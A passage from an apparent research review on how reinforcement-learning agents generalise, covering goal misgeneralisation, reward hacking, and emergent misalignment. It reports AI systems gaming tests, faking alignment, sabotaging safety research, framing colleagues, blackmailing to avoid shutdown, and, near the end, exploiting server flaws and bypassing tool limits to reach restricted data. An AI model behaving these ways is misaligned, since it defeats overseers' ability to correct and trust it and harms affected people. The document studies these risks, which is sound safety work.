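By 1911, though, much of the material was available. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent and had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Deriving general relativity from these ideas would still have been extraordinary, but closer to combining known pieces than the test's description might suggest. Asking the system for "a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" also gives away the choice of problem, which was part of Einstein's achievement.

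A weak result might also come from a shortage of data, because the world had produced far less text by 1911. Testing the claim about general environments would require keeping later knowledge out of the environments too, which would be harder than filtering a library by date. A physics simulator written today contains modern physics, and a modern proof library contains a century of later mathematics. Researchers would have to build the training environments using only what people knew in 1911, or the agent might learn from them what had been removed from the text.

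### The promise behind a benchmark score

Eugene Vinitsky, a reinforcement learning researcher, thinks the field has a general problem with claims of this kind. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper about a new algorithm implicitly makes a claim about generalisation. A score on Atari games matters only because of an unspoken promise that the improvement will transfer to some other problem, which the paper doesn't specify. Vinitsky calls this the hidden challenge problem.

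Benchmarks were more useful in computer vision, because its standard image collection was interesting in itself and resembled many other tasks that people wanted to solve. Reinforcement learning has no agreed equivalent, so readers can't tell from a benchmark result how well a method will work elsewhere, and they fall back on methods with a long record of success. Vinitsky uses this to explain why people still use variants of PPO, such as GRPO, even though PPO is about ten years old. Newer techniques usually become standard after they feature in a large breakthrough, even if they would make results worse on the next problem.

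The argument also applies to environments. A company that reports a gain on office tasks is implicitly promising something about jobs it hasn't tested. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are the kind that persuade people to adopt a whole training method, but they don't show which parts of the method produced them.

Vinitsky considers two remedies. The field could agree on challenge problems that people care about, but Vinitsky doubts that it has enough important problems that can be stated clearly. Or researchers could test each method on a very large number of benchmarks and rank the results by a fixed rule. This takes a lot of computing, since even 50 repetitions of an experiment may be too few for a reliable comparison. Faster simulators make it more practical, but they favour algorithms that need many environment steps over those that do a lot of computing per step. The benchmarks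 would also still be substitutes for a problem that nobody has specified.

To test the strong claim fairly, researchers would have to name the unsolved problem, or at least a large set of unsolved problems, before training starts. They would make several versions of one pre-trained model, for example one with broad reinforcement learning, one with the same amount of narrow training, and one with none. Each version would get the same tools, computing, number of attempts and human help on the same problems, and the researchers would publish every failure. If the broad training included mathematics, some of the problems would have to come from other fields, or the test would measure only in-domain generalisation.

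The number of problems matters more than their fame. Suppose the broadly trained version solves 9% of them, about OpenAI's rate in October, and another version solves 6%. With 100 problems, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 3.7 points, so luck could easily explain it. With 1,000 problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the difference would be fairly convincing. At $2,000 per attempt, running both versions once on each of 1,000 problems would cost $4 million, which a leading AI company could afford, though training them would cost much more.

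Experts would then have to compare each solution with the earlier literature, because the strong claim is about new methods as well as new answers. That judgement can be difficult, as with the exotic spheres, where the lead paper finishes a human programme but the Lean proof takes another route. The test should also include some problems whose solutions can only be checked by experiment, such as how to make a stronger alloy. Without such problems, a good result might mean only that agents can make discoveries where a computer can check the answer.

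## Arguments about what agents pursue in unfamiliar settings

Unlike reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a flawed reward. An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal if pursuing that goal earned as much reward in training as pursuing the intended one.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a well-known example of reward hacking from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to follow the course, but the reward counted points, and the agent earned many by spinning the boat in circles while it was on fire.

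*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose reward had no such error. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles and collecting penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had not learned the difference.

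Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent can still do the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. When they turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of skill. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Greater skill doesn't correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent can also have two problems at once, if its reward was already flawed and it learns the wrong goal from that reward.

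### What more varied training can fix

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when a wrong goal can survive training. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to that corner fails only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere. Going to the corner then costs at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, the wrong goal can survive whenever

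$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of the mazes after training have the cheese elsewhere, and that the agent loses more than $C$ in each of these by pursuing the wrong goal. Its average loss is then more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, an agent within 0.01 of perfect in training could lose more than 0.72 on average afterwards. The theorem shows that such a loss is possible but does not establish how often it will happen.

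Moving the cheese more often raises $\alpha$ and removes the problem. A generator that looks for high regret, like PAIRED's, should do this automatically, because the mouse's regret is highest in mazes where the cheese has been moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under any mixture of the mazes the generator can produce.

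Both remedies depend on the reward being correct in the unusual mazes, so variety does less to prevent reward hacking. If the grader mistakenly rewards reaching the corner, moving the cheese only trains the mouse further to ignore it. A regret-seeking generator might even favour tasks with faulty graders, because when only one of two agents has found an exploit, the difference in their scores looks just like a gap in skill.

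Varied training also has limits as a defence against goal misgeneralisation, because designers have to vary the right things. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user always met friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants after the user starts to prefer video calls. Designers can't vary every fact that stayed constant in training, because they won't think of most of them.

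### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose, for each user, which measurements an agent's reward depends on. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would change how the network selects and combines the measurements.

They leave the details open, but a simple version would give each signal $g_i$ a weight $w_i$:

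$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, g_i\Big]$$

The agent learns the policy $\pi_w$ that maximises the weighted signals, while a second process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction $U$. If the agent pushes the user to walk until they are exhausted and they complain, the second process lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep. The agent can therefore learn a lot on its own with only a small amount of human feedback.

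Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. They discuss the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth, and say that signs of human concern would change the AI's reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set each other when someone games those targets. They accept that such corrections can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

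### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning this kind of agent, agrees that reinforcement learning agents are the likely future of powerful AI. He thinks the two-level reward would fail, and his first objection is to the feedback. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. A much more powerful agent could force the user to exercise. User satisfaction is also just a measurement, which the agent could raise by threatening or manipulating the user. Adjusting the weights on these signals doesn't help if every combination of them is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it.

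That is a good reason to doubt that the proposal is safe for very capable agents. For weaker agents, it may work much as Silver and Sutton intend, because a user who notices the paint shaker will complain.

Byrnes accepts that developers can correct agents for now. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward or the environment. He expects this loop to produce impressive and profitable agents for quite a while, but to stop working once an agent can foresee that people will change it if they find out what it is trying to do. An agent with an unwanted goal then has a reason to hide that goal. Developers might see some clumsy attempts at concealment first, but he expects them to train those away and conclude that they have solved the problem.

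Correction can also come too late without any deception. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that never stopped learning to chop trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every one.

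The last step in Byrnes's argument is that such agents will be indifferent to people by default. An agent can learn exactly what people want without caring whether they get it, just as you can learn how to get ice cream by watching someone queue for it, without wanting any yourself. Most humans care because they have innate social drives, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent into a reward function. He therefore expects an agent that learned from rewards alone to be kind only when kindness benefits it.

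He makes an exception for today's language models, because pre-training turns the human behavior a model observes directly into its own behavior. He thinks we can take their apparent niceness largely at face value, with some caveats. His argument about indifference therefore applies best to agents that never learn from human text. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building such an agent. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's approach as "no pre-training, no human data".

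### Whether useful agents need honest rewards

A commenter on the post argued that reward hacking might hold back capabilities as well as safety. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rewards left almost nothing to exploit, but the rewards for most valuable work leave more. An agent that learns to write convincing papers with wrong results, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work, will stop getting better at the real job. If so, companies will have to solve much of the problem before they can build extremely capable agents, and they could use the same methods to make those agents safe.

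Byrnes replied that a company needs only a reward it can trust for the time being. Suppose the owner asks the agent to earn $1 billion and presses a reward button only after the money has arrived and someone has checked where it came from. A plan that merely sounds good would earn no reward. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes expects AI to be able to learn this way before it reaches human-level generality. The arrangement would work until the agent became capable enough to seize the button.

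As the commenter says, a company has to fix the hacks that make its product fail, but a coding agent that faked 1% of its results without anyone noticing might still be worth buying. In experiments with four deliberately exploitable games, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned exploits that raised their reward, sometimes while ordinary measures of performance held steady or improved. In those cases, a company that watched only the ordinary measures would not notice the exploits.

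Commercial pressure could therefore produce agents that behave well only where someone can check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats this as a plausible and serious kind of misalignment, even if the agent has no long-term plan. It also warns that the motives behind this behavior are unstable and could become more coordinated and long-term during deployment, for example through context that many copies of the agent share.

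The commenter's best response was that people could catch most hacks, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. As with grading, how much easier depends on the kind of work. Byrnes thinks the button would fail for alignment research in particular, because the agent would learn to convince its owner rather than to be right.

### Tasks that nobody has read

When people write the tasks, someone can read each one before an agent practises on it, but this is impractical when a system generates them. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 30 working years to read the 700,000 games that XLand's final agent trained on. Reading a sample would reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If one game in a thousand rewarded something harmful, the full set would contain about 700 such games, but a random sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of including none of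 them.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended systems are hard to control because their designers influence the result only indirectly. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives built into the system, and the incentives of the agents it produces. In ordinary training, the explicit incentives are usually a direct attempt to express the ideal objective, while in an open-ended system they are often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. The agents' own incentives can then differ from the explicit ones, as when evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control.

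Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether anyone can steer such a process. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve. They also point out that departing from the original incentives can be good, as when humans question their evolved desires and care about justice instead. This possibility makes it harder to say what a safe outcome would look like, and they offer few confident recommendations.

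Most of the environment generators built so far are easier to control than evolution. PAIRED generates mazes, but people wrote the reward for reaching the goal. SPADE is more worrying because its designer model writes the graders too. People can still inspect that model's instructions and reward, but they can't tell from these what every grader will reward.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that nobody can certify an open-ended system once and for all. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from an output $A$. A system can pass a safety check with threshold $\epsilon$ on one output and fail it on a later one:

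$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon, \qquad t < t' < t^*$$

This risk is real, but it doesn't follow from novelty alone. A program could keep generating stranger mazes without ever producing a harmful one. Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse. That is plausible when the amount of checking is fixed, but better checking tools might improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

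Their proposed remedies include low-compute monitors that screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable reviewers, and limits on how much each output can differ from the last. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues in favour of building open-ended systems, but includes human understanding and guidance in their minimum specification, because a system whose creations people can no longer understand would be less useful as well as less safe. That gives companies a reason to keep discoveries understandable, but less reason to keep training environments understandable, because a company can profit from an agent without anyone understanding the tasks it practised on.

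### Training on long tasks

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is most worried about how long the tasks last. The essay adapts a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and its argument has four steps:

1. Companies have strong economic reasons to train models on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a business. Money, influence and staying in operation help with nearly all of these tasks, so training rewards a model for seeking them.
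2. Enough of this training produces a coherent agent with long-term goals.
3. Most agents with long-term goals will pretend to be aligned during training so that their goals survive it.
4. Once an agent is pretending, training that rewards only outcomes no longer corrects its goals, which can drift anywhere.

In early 2024, Hubinger personally estimated a 20–25% chance that training on long tasks would be catastrophic. He estimated a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character the model had learned in pre-training, and a 5–10% chance of misalignment from pre-training alone, which he has since lowered to 1–5%. In November 2025, he still considered long tasks the greatest concern, but thought the problem had barely appeared because companies had done little training on them.

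The first step is easy to believe, since a company could earn a lot from an AI that runs a business. The second is less certain, because a model might learn to run shops well through a large collection of habits, or pursue only a high score on its current task, without forming a goal that lasts beyond that task. The argument also applies much less to broad training on short tasks, such as ten thousand different spreadsheet jobs, because these don't reward a model for spending months gaining power.

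### Whether human text keeps motives familiar

Hubinger thinks that small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out characters a model has already learned from text. Anthropic's *persona selection model* develops this idea into a theory, in which a language model is like an actor or author who can simulate a huge range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Anthropic reports that its assistants are strikingly human-like, even in ways nobody trained them to be. If the theory is right, an agent in an unfamiliar setting will do roughly what its character would do there, which people may be fairly good at predicting.

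But human text includes many villains as well as helpful assistants. A model that learns to cheat on its tasks might infer that its character is a cheat and misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes conflicting experimental results on how far this happens. Hubinger adds that more capable models can play more capable characters. Training for high scores may therefore favour a character based on the model's guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. If that character were misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

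Nobody knows how much reinforcement learning it would take to replace these characters with something else, and Anthropic's theory leaves the question open. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the persona selection model* pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which this replacement becomes significant as reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pre-training.

### Tests of the disputed premises

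Some of these premises don't need an experiment. Reported satisfaction can obviously differ from real satisfaction, and the theorems about the mouse follow from their assumptions. Researchers could test most of the others on models too weak to do much harm.

| Premise | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Making agents useful largely solves reward hacking | Across several generations of models, measure hacks that customers would notice and hacks they wouldn't | Only the noticeable hacks become rarer |
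| Human text keeps motives familiar | Show a model stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, then add more and more reinforcement learning | The stories gradually stop affecting its behaviour |
| Long tasks create long-term goals | Train copies of one model on short or long business tasks with equal computing, then test them on unrelated work | The copies seek resources and influence equally often |
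| Open-ended systems have predictable results | Run a system for a while, then continue several copies with different random choices | The copies produce agents with different goals |

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment of the second kind, in which a model is trained on fictional scenarios between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Hubinger wants to study long tasks with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they know what to look for. The test with copies comes from Ecoffet and colleagues.

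Finding out why an agent wants a high score is especially hard. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests first changing what a model believes its grader prefers. If the model's behaviour changes to match, it is seeking reward. The paper then suggests changing whether the model believes the grader has any power over its long-term goal. A model that tries to please only powerful graders is probably using reward as a means to something else. The experiments behind this proposal made the first kind of change, and their results are consistent with models wanting reward either for its own sake or as a means.

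## Experiments on goals and reward hacking outside training conditions

### A coin that moved

The first experiments to separate an agent's goal from its skills used the platform game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the far right, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

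An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it in many levels, so a raw success rate can be misleading. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

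The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end instead of learning to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the same reward, so researchers can't safely infer an agent's goal from its critic.

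Sometimes the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a maze game for reaching a yellow line, which didn't indicate whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

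To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in the new setting. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule $d$ without a goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight given to each possibility in advance. If the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, they tested a policy that reliably walked to the goal's former location. Its path was about eight million times more likely under the first explanation. The second explanation better fitted a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point. The sums quickly become impossible to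 compute in larger environments, so studies of language models have to judge goals from behaviour in selected tests.

### How many levels have to differ

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and that doing so in more levels helped more. Other experiments found different thresholds.

| Game | Change to the training levels | Result |
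|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin in a random place in 2% of levels | Much better pursuit of the moved coin |
| CoinRun (Shah and colleagues) | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level | Agent copes with coins anywhere |
| Maze (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese anywhere in a region near one corner | Agent relies on location until the region is quite large |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese elsewhere in some mazes | About 10% of mazes needed |
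| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese and dish apart in some mazes | About 1% of mazes needed |

No single percentage is enough for every game, and the kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Every ordinary CoinRun level has its own layout, which teaches an agent to handle new layouts. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so no number of these levels can teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand end. The same could happen with thousands of office tasks if, for example, the customer's wishes always matched the company's policy.

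### Searching for the rare levels

As the previous section explained, a generator that selects for high regret should favour mazes where the cheese has moved, even when such mazes are very rare, because it stores the highest-regret mazes it samples and returns to them. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 10,000, a mouse trained on random mazes hardly ever practises on such a maze, but a regret-based system can reuse the first one it finds. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, the maze's regret disappears and another maze can replace it in the store.

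Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the search for high-regret mazes is imperfect, the guarantee in their minimax regret theorem weakens only in proportion to the search's shortfall. Regret matters because training for the best worst-case score can still leave the wrong goal in place. If one maze offers almost no reward to anyone, the worst-case score is low whatever the mouse does, and doing better in other mazes doesn't raise it.

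They tested the idea on 15-by-15 grids, in the two cheese games and a version of the game with keys and chests. The share of training levels that could separate the goals ranged from zero to 10%, except in one setting where every level did. One regret-based method only stored and replayed levels, while another, ACCEL, also made altered copies of them. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed 10%. When ACCEL was given each level's best possible score, it was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

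That version relied on a separate program that solved every level to find the best possible score, which a real system wouldn't have. The more practical version estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average score on a level from its best score so far. With keys and chests, this version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary random training. When chests are rare, the agent seldom opens many by luck, so its best score stays low and the system underestimates the regret. Many valuable tasks, such as open research questions, would have the same problem because nobody can calculate the best possible score.

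The methods also failed when no training level separated the two goals, because there was no such level to store. ACCEL overcame this when it could alter levels by moving the cheese away from the corner, an ability someone had already given it. For an agent in an office environment, the equivalent would be a generator that could vary whichever fact the agent had wrongly relied on.

### When language models learn to cheat on tests

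The rewards in these games were correct. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied language models trained with flawed rewards. The experiments used coding environments from Anthropic's own training that had exploitable tests. For instance, a program could pass by exiting before the tests ran. The researchers told the models about such tricks, either through hints in the prompt or by first training them on made-up articles describing them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for using the tricks.

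The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests. They pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Preventing the hacks stopped it, and more varied safety training also helped. The most reliable remedy that left the hacking in place was inoculation prompting, in which developers state in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable. With this prompt, the misbehaviour didn't spread in the same way.

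This fits the previous section's idea that a model that learns to cheat may take on the character of a cheater, because a model with permission breaks no rule. If so, the effect of a reward may depend on how the model interprets the rewarded action.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models: Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Nearly every model learned to hack when the prompt described the tricks, even though the prompt also asked it not to use them. When the models knew about the tricks only from about 70,000 made-up documents, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models didn't.

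Misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows some of the most misaligned runs with hints, and every run that learned to hack from documents alone. The average covers six tests, including one in which the model can frame a colleague for its own benefit. The last column shows how often it did.

| Model | Source of the tricks | Average misbehaviour | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Hints | 4.0% | 18% |
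| Olmo 32B | Hints | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

A single test accounts for most of the misbehaviour in these averages. In the worst run, framing a colleague contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so the model misbehaved often in that situation and rarely in most others. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when it trained with no hacks available, which makes its increase harder to attribute to hacking. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge than Anthropic's because the original judges had counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misaligned. The stricter judge may have lowered their rates.

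Inoculation prompting didn't clearly help either. Golechha and colleagues tried it on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and models with inoculation prompts had the highest rates on two of the tests.

### A prompt that worked and documents that didn't

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got results closer to Anthropic's with a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned on a combined score of ten measures. With an inoculation prompt, the models hacked just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

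The two replications used different models, problems and training settings, and neither isolates the reason for the disagreement over inoculation. In both, as in Anthropic's study, researchers described the hacks to the models in hints or documents. In another experiment, open models that found hacks on their own hacked often but showed almost no broad misalignment. The hints and documents may therefore contribute to broad misalignment, for example by presenting hacking as a single kind of bad behaviour. If so, the results apply less to companies whose models discover hacks during ordinary training.

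An inoculation prompt also requires the developer to control the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could protect a model in advance, before training in which nobody intervenes. They trained Llama on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model's answers reflected this view on every measure they tried. Its answers described reward hacking favorably, maintained that position in debates and approved of the model's own hacks.

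But once the model had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without documents. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.008$, the lowest value possible with so few runs). Some of the difference comes from one test on which the documents alone had raised misbehaviour, but the result held when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

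Such documents could still influence what the model learned later. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it judged actions by their consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. The original model had no strong link between the two, so the documents only had to create one. Jose and Stastny suggest that the inoculation failed because it had to override an existing link between hacking and bad behaviour, which is harder.

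This evidence comes from one model and one set of problems, and companies train on far more documents. Still, it shows that a model's stated views can be a poor guide to its behaviour after further training. A company might get excellent answers when it asks a model about its values, then find that a long period of reinforcement learning generalised in the opposite direction. A remedy that appears to work may also fail in situations nobody tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

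### Training on reasons

Anthropic had more success with another kind of misbehaviour. In fictional scenarios, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime to achieve a goal or avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the scenarios the models acted on their own with tools.

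Researchers first tried training on situations like those in the tests. They generated thousands of scenarios in which the model could reach its goal unethically, kept about 10,000 responses in which it didn't, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they instead used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With about three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. The actions were acceptable in both sets of responses, so the improvement seems to come from the explanations.

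Training the model on scenarios similar to these tests lowered its scores on them, but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Such training can therefore leave a developer worse off, because the tests no longer reveal a problem that remains.

The data that carried over best was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. This improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave,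 the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm.

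Making that reinforcement learning more varied also helped. The researchers took conversations in which users made harmful requests, then added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. The tools were useless for the requests, but models trained this way improved faster on the scenarios where they had to act. This is a small, direct example of more varied environments improving a model's behavior in unfamiliar ones.

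These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes the model, and most of the comparisons used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning tests rewarded harmless behaviour. Training agents on sales or programming would reward something else and might undo the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

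OpenAI's study of training on fictional scenarios, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found less encouraging results. As Jose and Stastny summarise it, the benefits appeared in tests similar to the training documents but often vanished in more realistic tests or after further training. The two companies used different data and models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

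In December 2026, seven months after the advice experiments, Anthropic's own interpretability team judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the success Kutasov and colleagues reported hasn't become the normal result. The team's view is consistent with their findings, since they reported on the methods that worked best and their own first attempt generalised badly.

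Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some misalignment tests rely on written reasoning, so a future model might score lower on them because it behaves better or because it writes down less of its reasoning.

### Skills and goals measured together

The cheese games provide the clearest comparison. When mazes with the cheese away from the corner were too rare in training, ordinary training produced mice that scored well in familiar mazes but used their navigation skills in new ones to reach the corner, which they did very well, instead of the cheese. The CoinRun comparison is less direct because Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on ordinary levels but counted missed coins on altered ones.

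The nearest equivalent for language models comes from the research group EleutherAI, whose *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed grader. After training on some of the exploits, Qwen models hacked unfamiliar graders more often, but only when prompted to. GPT-OSS models did so with or without such a prompt. Apparently, both learned a hacking skill that carried over to new graders, but only the GPT-OSS models also learned an inclination to use it.

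Most other studies measure either skills or goals, but not both. Jose and Stastny tested whether misbehaviour spread, but not whether the model got better at programming in new environments. Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct in dilemmas, not skill at unfamiliar work. The experiments that moved agents between shops, kitchens and laboratories reported success rates, but a low success rate could mean either that an agent didn't know how to do the task or that it was pursuing something else. None of these studies increased the number of training environments while tracking skills and goals separately.

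The small games were deliberately designed so that two goals coincided in training. Their results show that skills can carry over to new conditions even when the intended goal does not, but we can't infer from them how often two goals would coincide by accident across thousands of ordinary software tasks.

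## Observed behaviour of deployed agents in unforeseen situations

Researchers designed the situations in those experiments, so they could find only the kinds of trouble they had thought to test for. Incident reports cover situations nobody planned, and Anthropic and OpenAI published several detailed ones in 2026. Most concern agents that the companies or their partners were using internally or testing, often with safeguards switched off, so they are weaker evidence about the products customers use.

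### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems. Claude ran commands on other people's servers by exploiting a flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted or paid data without permission, and got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

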